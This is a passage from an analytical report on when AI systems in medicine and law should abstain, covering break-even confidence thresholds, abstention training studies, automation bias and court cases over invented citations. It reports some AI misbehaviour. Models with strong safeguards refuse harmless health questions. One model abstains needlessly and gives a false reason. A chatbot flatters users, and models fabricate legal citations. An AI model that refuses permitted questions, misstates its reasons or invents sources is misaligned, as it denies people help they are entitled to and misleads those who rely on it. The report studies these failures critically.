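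Stated confidence does better in the table than in experiments. A model can state that the law is unsettled or that it needs the patient's weight, which a single probability can't express, but it usually has to be asked specifically. A model asked "Have courts in this state disagreed about this?" can report a dispute it has read about, while "How confident are you, from 1 to 5?" gets one number for six different problems. The classifiers that Wagner trained on models' hidden states might also learn to tell the unknowns apart, but someone would first have to label examples of each kind.

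The last column is the hardest because a model trained mostly on text that states the old rule may be confident in it. If the model gives that rule a probability of 90%, there is a 35% chance that ten sampled answers will all state it, and even a nine-to-one split has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Asking the model how sure it is may not help, because hundreds of the articles it was trained on support the old rule. Checking its answer against other models may not help either, because they were trained on the same articles. A poorly informed model might give a different answer each time, which the detector would flag.

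Only a check against outside evidence can reliably catch a superseded answer, and only if the collection includes the new guideline. Wang and colleagues' challenge looks promising because a search for evidence against the old rule might turn up the revision, but they didn't test it on superseded answers. It could also do harm, since a collection full of old documents might lead a model to replace the new rule with the old one.

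Checks on evidence can suggest that a question is open but can't prove it, because the search may have missed an answer. If a search returns no ruling on subtenants, the courts may never have decided the point, or the one decision on it may use the word "sublessee". A detector can report which databases it searched, with which terms and on what date, so a lawyer can judge whether the search was thorough enough to call the question open.

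## Deciding when to hold back

Someone has to set the confidence score below which the system won't answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do and on what happens to a person who doesn't get an answer.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *k*, and referring the question to a person costs *r*. If the answer is right with probability *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*)*k* on average, while a referral always costs *r*. Answering is better when (1 − *p*)*k* < *r*, or

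*p* > 1 − *r*/*k*

If a referral costs a tenth as much as a mistake, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives the same rule with the cost of a mistake set to 1, and links it to Chow's earlier work on when a classifier should reject a case. The threshold of L/(1 + L) from Kalai and colleagues is the same rule expressed in points instead of costs. Demir's cost ratio for legal citations corresponds to *k*/*r*.

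Suppose a man asks a routine question, whether he can move his daily water tablet from the morning to the evening. A wrong answer means some nights of getting up to urinate, which he counts as 20 units of trouble. Calling the pharmacist is 2 units, so the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. If he had to drive an hour to reach a pharmacist, which is 10 units, the threshold would fall to 50%.

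An emergency is harder because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose a woman writes that her husband has felt weak and dizzy since lunch. These are illustrative costs:

| Reply | If it is an emergency | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 100 | 0 |
| Go to hospital now | 0 | 10 |
| Call a nurse line that answers at once | 3 | 3 |
| Call a nurse line that rings back in two hours | 63 | 3 |

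With a nurse available at once, the model should say "stay at home" only if it is at least 97% confident that there is no emergency (1 − 3/100), and "go to hospital" only if it is at least 70% confident that there is one (1 − 3/10). When the chance of an emergency is between 3% and 70%, it should refer the couple to the nurse. If the nurse rings back in two hours, waiting is dangerous, so the referral is the best choice only between 7.5% and 10%, and above 10% the model should send him to hospital.

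Without a nurse line, he should go if the chance of an emergency is above one in eleven, or about 9%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, derives the same threshold for cases where a missed emergency is ten times as harmful as a needless referral to emergency care. There can therefore be good reason to advise him to go now even when a model is 85% sure that nothing serious is wrong. A detector based only on confidence in a diagnosis would withhold that advice.

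In the legal example, the piano teacher receives an eviction lawsuit on a Thursday and has five days to file a reply. If weekends count, her deadline is Tuesday. If they don't, it is the following Thursday. The model is 90% sure that they don't. If she replies late, she could lose the flat, which she counts as 200 hours of trouble. Calling a legal aid office takes 2 hours. These figures put the threshold at 99%, so at 90% the model shouldn't tell her "Thursday".

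If she asks on Tuesday afternoon, after the office has closed, answering "ask a lawyer" is no safer than answering "Thursday", because either reply leaves a 10% chance that she misses the deadline. Although the deadline is uncertain, the model should tell her to file today, which is in time under both counts.

### What the costs leave out

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses an example in which a false alarm costs 20, a miss costs 80 and the event has a 30% chance of happening. Acting costs 14 on average and holding back costs 24, so acting is better. Often, though, nobody has stated the costs. If either one is missing, no decision follows, so a model has to check that it has both before it calculates anything.

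Test designers decide how heavily a wrong answer counts relative to an abstention, whether they mean to or not. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a radiology test of 200 cases. A right diagnosis given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Under this rule, a confident diagnosis raises the expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold suits a hospital only if a mistake is twice as bad as referring the case to a radiologist, and a missed tumour is surely far worse than that. Even under this lenient rule, the best of 16 models scored 758 out of 2,000, compared with 988.7 for a panel of radiologists. Several models would have scored much better by answering less often, so many of their diagnoses were probably more likely to be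 wrong than right.

Holding back can also do harm. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports on a study in which Stanford and Harvard researchers gave 31 AI tools 100 real cases that doctors had referred to specialists. About 77% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary blood test. The researchers also scored a hypothetical tool that always advised doing nothing. It would have caused severe harm in one of every 3.5 cases, more often than any real tool, while the best real tools did so in about one of every 11.5. Telling GPT-5 to be less cautious made its advice safer. But a referral differs from advising no action, because it keeps someone working on the case.

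Referring too many cases is also a problem. Cortico, a Canadian medical software company, tested 20 models on its own benchmark. The safest model needlessly escalated 28% of harmless cases and missed 2% of those that needed prompt attention. If 100 of every 1,000 patients needed prompt attention, that model would escalate 252 harmless cases and miss 2 urgent ones. Escalating everybody would catch those two but add 648 needless escalations, or 324 for each additional urgent case caught.

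The formula also assumes that *p* is accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such a scoring rule rewards a model for answering at the right times but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of success accurately.

### When no answer counts as right

For a contested question, *p* depends on what "right" means. Three of five doctors would restart the anticoagulant for the mother whose bleed was in her brain. If "right" means what most doctors would say, "restart" has a *p* of about 0.6, and a system with a 90% threshold withholds it. If "right" means what a responsible body of doctors would accept, as in the *Bolam* test, *p* is close to 1 for both "restart" and "leave it off", so the same system could give either answer. Neither result serves the family, who need to know that the doctors disagree.

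When a question is open, *p* may have nothing to measure. On Hart's view, the question of whether the statute protects the subtenant has no right answer yet. A model could estimate how the state's supreme court would rule, but that is a forecast, and the court may never hear such a case.

One solution is to apply the threshold to a statement about what the profession knows, such as "No court that binds this judge has decided the point". If the model's confidence in that statement is 95% and the threshold is 90%, it should output the statement, even though it can't answer the original question. A system built this way needs one confidence score for its answer and another for the claim that the answer is unsettled.

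### Withholding a right answer

A model may also hold back an answer that it knows. *When silence is safer*, a review of studies of abstention in healthcare, divides abstention by motive. In uncertainty-driven abstention, the model's confidence is too low, as when it won't give a dose of ibuprofen without the child's weight. In safety-driven abstention, the information could lead to harm, as when a model won't explain how to obtain morphine without a prescription, though it may be quite sure of the answer.

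The break-even formula in the review's decision-theoretic account of abstention shows why abstaining because of uncertainty and abstaining to prevent harm need separate treatment. If a right answer does harm *h*, the expected harm of answering is (1 − *p*)*k* + *ph*. At full confidence this equals *h*, so if *h* is greater than *r*, greater confidence can't justify answering. A better detector of unknowns would therefore not stop a model from giving correct but dangerous instructions.

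According to the review, most methods rely on a separate tool to decide when to abstain, and few benchmarks test abstention in realistic medical situations. The review proposes an evaluation framework and tests it in a proof of concept, which shows that such tests can be run but is not enough to rank models for a hospital.

Safety rules can also block harmless questions. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues wrote 31,920 harmless prompts close to sensitive subjects such as self-harm. They score "safe completion", which means giving as much general guidance as possible without harmful detail. *Health-ORSC-Bench* found that, across 30 models, those with stronger safeguards tended to give less helpful replies. A hospital that counted refusals of harmless questions as detected unknowns would overestimate how often its model detects uncertainty, because safety rules caused those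 refusals.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can score wrong answers and "I don't know" differently during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions from MedMCQA. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount *a* that they varied. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is 2*p* − 1, so answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" when *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2.

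| Points for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

Neither model abstained at −0.5 (the top row) because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model never gains by abstaining at that value. Jha and colleagues recommend moderate values, from about −0.25 to 0.3, but a setting that works for one model can make another useless. Granite behaved much as it had before training at the lower end of that range and stopped answering altogether at the upper end, the collapse that Arora and colleagues changed their training objective to avoid.

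Qwen's best-looking result, in the bottom row, also meant fewer correct answers. Before this training, when it could already choose "I don't know", it got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong. Training lowered both figures by about 17 points and raised abstention by 34. The trained model is therefore better only if a mistake is more than about twice as bad as a referral. That threshold is rough because the test set had around 100 questions.

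Jha and colleagues also report "abstention recall", which is the number of abstentions divided by abstentions plus wrong answers. This measure counts every abstention as justified, so Granite would get a perfect score by never answering.

The same problem affects an example that Jha and colleagues present as a success. The question asks what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The monitor is a heat-sensitive label with a square inside a circle. The square darkens as the vial warms, and health workers can use the vaccine while the square is still lighter than the circle. The options describe the colours, and the listed answer is that the circle is darker than the square. Granite chose "I don't know" because the question supposedly lacked context about what the colours mean. They call this a correct abstention on an underspecified question.

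They are partly right, because the question is badly written. It was presumably meant to ask which colours show that the vaccine is usable, but it doesn't say so. Granite gave a different reason for abstaining. The meaning of the colours is standard knowledge for anyone who gives vaccines, so this was a model gap. If Granite would only have guessed, it was right to abstain, but its explanation was still wrong. A nurse who read it might look for a missing detail about the vial when all she needs is the chart that explains the label. By the dataset's answer key, the abstention was needless.

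*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a better check, applied to mathematics. A version of the model trained without any penalty for mistakes attempts the questions that the cautious model declined to answer. When training deducted 10 points for a wrong answer, the cautious model declined about a third of the problems in the MATH dataset, and the penalty-free version got 75.2% of those right. Declining was still the better choice overall, because answering is worthwhile at that penalty only above about 91% confidence. Answering them would have scored 0.752 − 10 × 0.248, or about −1.7 points per problem. With a penalty of 1, answering the same problems would have gained about half a point each.

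These methods mostly teach a model to recognise questions it would get wrong, but a model can also learn to recognise an incomplete file. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) discusses ConfiDx, a model trained to identify cases with too little clinical data for a definite diagnosis. This approach seems closer to what doctors need, although someone has to label which files are incomplete.

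### What should replace the answer

A system that holds back still has to say something. Lesaca (2026), in *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer*, a physician's opinion piece, argues that a refusal shouldn't automatically count as a failure. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, object that "I don't know" gives up the chance to find an answer. They accept it for questions nobody can answer, such as what the weather will be in 2050. For other questions, they want the model to work out why it is uncertain, then search if it lacks a document, ask the user if the question is ambiguous, or reason step by step if the problem is hard.

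The ConfuseBench benchmark has 650 cases from general and technical question sets. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, correctly identified the cause of uncertainty in only 41% to 55% of cases. Always choosing "ambiguous" would have scored 38%. Llama 3 70B came close to doing this, as it correctly labeled 97% of ambiguous questions but 2% of questions that were too hard for it. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York, the search returns pages about London, and the model asks whether the user meant London.

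Liu and colleagues propose that the model first write the follow-up question it needs answered. If that question has one factual answer, the model should look it up. If several answers would fit, only the user can choose among them. If the follow-up merely repeats the original question, the model hasn't understood the problem and should reason further.

This procedure makes sense for the kinds of uncertainty in ConfuseBench, which the model or the user can resolve, but it could do harm on an open question. Whether a binding court has ruled on subtenants is a matter of fact, so the model would keep searching for a ruling that doesn't exist. GPT-4o also played the user and supplied every clarification, but a real user, such as a frightened relative, may not know which drugs her mother takes.

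There is good evidence that people need clarifying questions from a model. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model and some with their usual sources. Those who used the model made no better decisions than the others and often didn't know what information to give it. If the only reply were "I can't tell from this", such people still wouldn't know what to add.

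Instead of asking for a missing fact, a model can sometimes give an answer that covers each possibility. When the parent asks about paracetamol without giving her daughter's weight, the model can tell her to multiply the weight in kilograms by 15 to get the dose in milligrams (180 mg for a 12 kg child) and to stay within the leaflet's maximum. Joan's doctor needs only two answers under CHADS2, one with diabetes and one without. But five unknown yes-or-no facts could require 32 answers, and it is then easier on the user to ask about one or two of the facts.

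For contested questions, the model can give a range of professional views instead of a single answer. But a patient who wanted advice then gets a debate, and listing two views can suggest an even split even if 95% of doctors hold one of them. The model should therefore say roughly how opinion divides, if a survey or guideline gives that information. It shouldn't estimate the division from its own repeated answers, since the models in *AcuityBench* couldn't reproduce the spread of doctors' votes.

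Some systems combine several of these replies. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) sets one threshold for passing a question up from the base model and another for abstaining. The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* describes BODHI, a prompting method in which the model first lists its information gaps and any warning signs, then picks one of four kinds of response based on its confidence and the case's complexity. It answers a simple case when its confidence is high and refers a complex case to a human expert when its confidence is low. This method can fail when a case is simple, uncertain and urgent, as with the husband who feels dizzy. Confidence and complexity don't show how long he can wait, so the check for warning signs has to override them.

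### One threshold for different patients

A threshold for abstaining that works well on average can fail some of the people it covers. Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied image and text classifiers in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), before the current generation of language models. They found that letting the classifiers abstain raised overall accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups, and sometimes lowered accuracy for the group that was already worst off.

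That happens if the mistakes on one group are confident ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease that looks like a common one. A model will often name the common disease with high confidence, and name the rare one only hesitantly:

| Patients | Right with no threshold | Answered with a threshold | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with the common disease | 80% | 650 | 92% |
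| 100 with the rare disease | 40% | 40 | 25% |
| All 1,000 | 76% | 690 | 88% |

For patients with the rare disease, the threshold removed 30 of the 40 right answers but only 30 of the 60 wrong ones. A hospital that saw only the bottom row would think the threshold had worked.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* found no significant correlation between how accurate a model was in a medical discipline and how often it abstained from answering there. This suggests that models don't reliably abstain more in the disciplines where they are weak, so a patient asking about one of those disciplines can't count on the model to be more cautious.

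A patient's wording can also affect whether a model answers. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* tested whether models would put a number on words that describe medical risk. They often declined, though earlier research had found that patients want numbers. They declined more often when the wording was anxious or the condition severe. Severity might justify some of this, because a mistake about a serious illness does more harm, but anxiety is a poor reason because "rare" means the same odds whether or not the patient is anxious.

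A person who writes in a language that is scarce in a model's training data could get more abstentions or more confident mistakes. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the model the same questions in that language and in one that is well represented, then compare needless abstentions and premature answers separately. Comparing abstention rates alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that knows less in one language should abstain more in it.

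Referrals are also a greater burden for some people than for others. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites a survey in which people without regular primary care were especially likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Suppose a mistake does 100 units of harm. If a referral does 5 units of harm to someone who can see a doctor tomorrow, the chatbot should answer that person only when it is at least 95% confident. If a referral does 40 units to someone who would lose a day's pay and travel for hours, the threshold drops to 60%. Using 95% for both sends the second person away too often, but applying the formula correctly to each is still unfair, because it gives the people with the least access to doctors the least reliable answers. A free nurse line would do more good than either threshold because it makes the referral itself less of a burden.

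The usual technical remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, but this requires a lot of data. With the margin for chance that Dong and Shinnou use, a hospital that wants an error rate of at most 10%, with a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, needs at least 150 answered calibration questions from a group, even if the model gets every one right. With 50 questions, the margin alone is 17 percentage points. Few hospitals have 150 labelled cases of a rare disease. The model also can't apply the rare-disease threshold to a patient until it identifies that disease as a possibility, which it tends not to do.

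## Risks of use in clinics, law offices and courts

A threshold determines which answers are flagged, but a doctor or lawyer still has to decide what to do about each flagged answer. Without a detector, the main risk is that nobody notices a bad answer. A detector lowers that risk, but it can also lead people to trust every unflagged answer, or show so many flags that people ignore them. If a flagged answer causes harm, the person who saw the flag may be blamed.

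### When a detector leaves more mistakes

Suppose doctors at a clinic get 1,000 answers from a model, 50 of them wrong. They check 40% of the answers at random, and a check always exposes a mistake, so they catch 20 of the 50. The clinic then installs a detector. If it flags a share *s* of the wrong answers, and the doctors check a share *f* of the flagged answers and *u* of the others, the share of mistakes they catch is

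*sf* + (1 − *s*)*u*

Suppose the detector flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers (*s* = 0.8) and 200 of the right ones. Doctors who check only the flagged answers, and check all of them, catch 40 mistakes, compared with 20 without the detector. But five in six flags are false alarms, so the doctors may lose patience. If they check only 40% of the flagged answers and 10% of the rest, they catch 17 mistakes, fewer than they did without the detector.

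They also make 172 checks instead of 400, so the clinic may be pleased with the time saved. Researchers can measure *s* and the number of false alarms by testing a detector on its own, but they have to watch people use it to measure *f* and *u*.

### Accepting advice that carries no flag

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest measurement of it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

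| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI product was fictional, and a real one might make fewer mistakes, so a hospital might not see the same figures.

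Language models can mislead doctors too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictional cases after 20 hours of training in AI. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a similar result. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to make the right decision, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

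One trial in real clinics found no such effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The trial's report calls this compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's output. The result is reassuring, but if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have done anyway, the notes would look alike even if the doctors had accepted every suggestion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give doctors deliberately wrong advice, which they can't ethically do when those doctors are treating real patients.

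None of these experiments included a detector, so they show how doctors treat confident advice that comes without a warning. A detector could make doctors even more trusting. Once they have seen it catch a few mistakes, they may assume that any answer without a flag is sound, even one based on an outdated dosing rule, which confidence signals rarely catch. These studies covered only health professionals. The evidence on lawyers comes mostly from judges' accounts of what went wrong.

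### What confidence scores and warnings change

People respond to signs of doubt, but often by trusting all answers less. In one experiment reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), users accepted recommendations with high confidence scores more often than those with low scores, which helps if the scores are accurate. In another, hedged wording lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but it didn't make users more accurate.

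Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. Without hedging, people accept 90 answers, of which 72 are right and 18 are wrong. With hedging, they accept 60, of which 48 are right and 12 are wrong. A hospital that counted only the mistakes would find 6 fewer and consider the hedging a success, even though people also accepted 24 fewer right answers and the share of accepted answers that were right stayed at 80%.

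*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered numerical questions about images and logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI model. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions they became more confident after relying on the model badly. The LSAT tests reasoning and requires no legal knowledge, so these results are weak evidence of how a practising lawyer would treat a doubtful citation.

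Warnings can also lower people's trust in a model without much reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners above a chatbot that flatters users and agrees with them. Each of the 2,610 participants saw no banner, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a notice that it tended to agree with users, or the same notice with a description of the effects. The last two lowered trust in the chatbot's performance slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations, and had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. The plain AI notice did not significantly change any of the participants' opinions of the chatbot.

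Patients may be easier to sway than professionals because they have less knowledge to check an answer against. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), laypeople diagnosed themselves and then heard an AI agree or disagree. They became more confident when it agreed and often changed their minds when it disagreed. The AI's agreement or disagreement affected them more than its accuracy did. The study suggests asking people why their first guess might be wrong and having them consider other diagnoses. For a contested question, this meets their needs better than a percentage does.

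*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, tests a detector's display more directly, with physicians using ChatGPT-5.1. The display shows the model's average accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Including average accuracy is sensible, given a finding cited in *Referential Uncertainty* that the accuracy people observe affects their choices more than the confidence a model states. But the colours can warn doctors only about mistakes that the confidence score detects.

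### Too many flags

Hospitals have long had warnings that doctors ignore. A 2006 review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, since an alert about a drug combination doesn't help a doctor who chose that combination deliberately. But doctors who get used to overriding alerts may also override the ones that matter.

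Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received automated reminders during visits. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in the same visit. At that rate, a clinician would be about a quarter as likely to accept a reminder in a visit with five reminders as in a visit with one. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders probably involved sicker patients and less time, which may explain part of the drop.

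Neither study involved language models, and both concern medicine. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) argues that clinicians may also ignore uncertainty information from AI if it is complicated or fits badly into their work, and then treat each result as either right or wrong. This is plausible, but the claim comes from a review and isn't backed by an experiment. Lawyers may well react the same way, because most of the citations flagged by a detector like Jev would be sound if the right case were rarely missing.

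Users can miss a warning shown with a doubtful answer, so a developer can withhold the answer instead. If the model doesn't give a dose until the nurse enters the child's weight, the nurse can't overlook that the weight is missing. But every false alarm then interrupts someone, so withholding suits questions where a wrong answer is dangerous and the missing fact is easy to get, while a colour or banner is enough for minor doubts.

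### Who takes the blame for a flag

A flag also creates a record that someone received a warning. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist worked without AI, 56% sided with the patient. This rose to 73% when an AI system flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed. When the system also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, not significantly different from the result without AI.

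The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the flag itself made the mistake look worse. A doctor who knows this has a reason to act on every flag, including the many false ones, by ordering another scan or referring the patient. Telling the jurors how often the system's flags were false lowered the 73% to 49%, so hospitals have a legal as well as a medical reason to record a detector's false alarms. The experiment covered only radiology, and its jurors read short summaries instead of hearing a trial.

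Similar incentives could influence what hospitals buy. If a warning that a doctor overrode is easy to use against the hospital in court, and a missing warning is hard to prove, the hospital may prefer a system that never expresses doubt, even though its doctors would have less information.

### Harm from medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice of 31 AI tools on 100 referred cases and found that most of the severe errors were omissions. For each case, the researchers listed the tests, drugs, referrals and other steps that a doctor might consider, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated every step for benefit and harm. The researchers counted a harm as severe only if all three agreed, so the totals for severe harm are conservative.

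The worst tool's advice could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of the cases. The study scored recommendations that nobody followed, so this figure measures potential harm rather than actual injuries. Before the test, specialists had adjusted the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of the cases. Questions straight from a busy clinic would lack more details, and the tools might do worse on them.

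Omissions also made up half of all harmful errors when milder ones were included. This is a problem for detectors because most score what a model has written. If a plan for a patient with chest pain leaves out an essential blood test, every sentence in it may still be correct and deserve high confidence. To catch the omission, a detector would have to compare the plan with a list of what such a patient needs. The checklist for Colorado's benefit claims does this with legal requirements.

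The hypothetical tool that always advised doing nothing did badly in more cases than any real tool, but it made fewer severe errors than the two worst real tools, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini. It made 29, while they made about 40 each, in fewer cases. The best tools made 12 to 15.

The researchers also measured "restraint", which is higher when a tool sticks to clearly appropriate steps and leaves out ones the experts considered uncertain. Safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. Making the restrained GPT-5 bolder improved its safety, but making the already bold Gemini 2.5 Flash bolder reduced its safety. A detector that deletes every doubtful step from a treatment plan could therefore cause harm with one model and prevent it with another. Having other models review the first model's plan worked better. The best teams of three models scored 8 points higher on safety than the best single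 models, and teams that mixed models from different companies did best.

### Invented cases in court

Harm in court is easier to document because judges record what happened. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which generative AI produced false material, usually invented citations. It includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and excludes fake citations that didn't come from AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. The database had 1,352 by April 2026, and Demir counted 2,203 in the autumn, 1,264 of them from 2026.

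Part of that growth comes from better searching. Demir's total includes 939 matters from before 2026, over 200 more than the database listed at the end of December. The count also can't show how often lawyers who use AI make such mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

National lists are smaller and use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's list, reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to a Romanian news report, *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță*. Lawyers, prosecutors and police officers were among those responsible. One junior lawyer attributed a passage to a statute that didn't contain it.

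An American trademark case shows that a legal brief can contain false citations even after AI review. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a defence lawyer who found cases through an internet search and then put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. When the judge ordered him to explain himself, his response contained another false citation. After she warned him that he still had to verify his cases, he filed a further brief that cited one more nonexistent case. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client because of the lawyer's conduct. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the errors.

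The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing clients before it for two years, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026). She had cited invented cases, invented paragraphs of real judgments, and real judgments that contradicted her argument. The court said a "cursory" search of its database would have exposed many of the errors.

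Judges make these mistakes too. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that a law clerk had drafted with AI. The order cited a nonexistent appeals decision, misquoted the law under challenge and relied on statements from fictitious people. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out the judge's later order and sent the case to another judge. An error in an order is worse than one in a brief because no opposing lawyer can check the order before it takes effect.

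Invented cases are easy to detect because software can check whether a citation exists. But about 42% of the matters Demir counted involved a real authority that didn't support the lawyer's point, and someone has to read the decision to notice that. If the lawyer cited the decision to answer a question that no court has decided, even reading it may not reveal that the question is open.

### Legal research tools

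Companies that sell legal research tools have tried to prevent these errors by having a model answer from real cases that it retrieves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading tools of this kind, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, still gave false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers. Demir notes that general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time in another study, but the two studies used different questions, so comparing these rates doesn't show precisely how much retrieval helps.

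Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, and the companies have since changed their products. In October 2025, Vals AI tested three specialist tools and ChatGPT on about 200 legal research questions. All four scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. Westlaw and Lexis, which many US lawyers use, weren't included. The overall scores also don't show how many wrong answers came with a warning.

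Demir cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations didn't steadily become rarer with newer models. GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. He also mentions an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The worst documented harm from deciding without enough evidence came from conventional software, years before language models were in wide use. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to check benefit claims for fraud. Afane and colleagues report that it falsely accused more than 20,000 people. Many had their wages or tax refunds seized before the state admitted the errors, and at least one person killed herself after receiving a demand for $50,000 in penalties.

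The system compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud. A mismatch is a good reason to question a claimant, but many innocent mistakes can cause one. The system treated the lack of a reply as proof that the claimant had lied, even though nothing showed whether the person had meant to deceive anyone.

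The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings the system had made without human involvement, and 93% of them were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 31,000 or so, and 44% of those were wrong. Human review helped, but not nearly enough, perhaps because officials started from a finding of fraud. If the system had instead reported "records don't match, claimant not reached", they would have known what to find out.

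Agencies are now testing language models for related work. Colorado has piloted tools to assist the officials who decide claims, and New Hampshire is trying one that collects more facts when a person first applies. Using a model to collect facts is safer than using it to decide claims, because a claimant can answer an unnecessary question in a few minutes but may lose a house after a false accusation.

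### What the rules require

None of the main rules requires a system to show how uncertain each answer is. They mostly leave it to the professional to notice.

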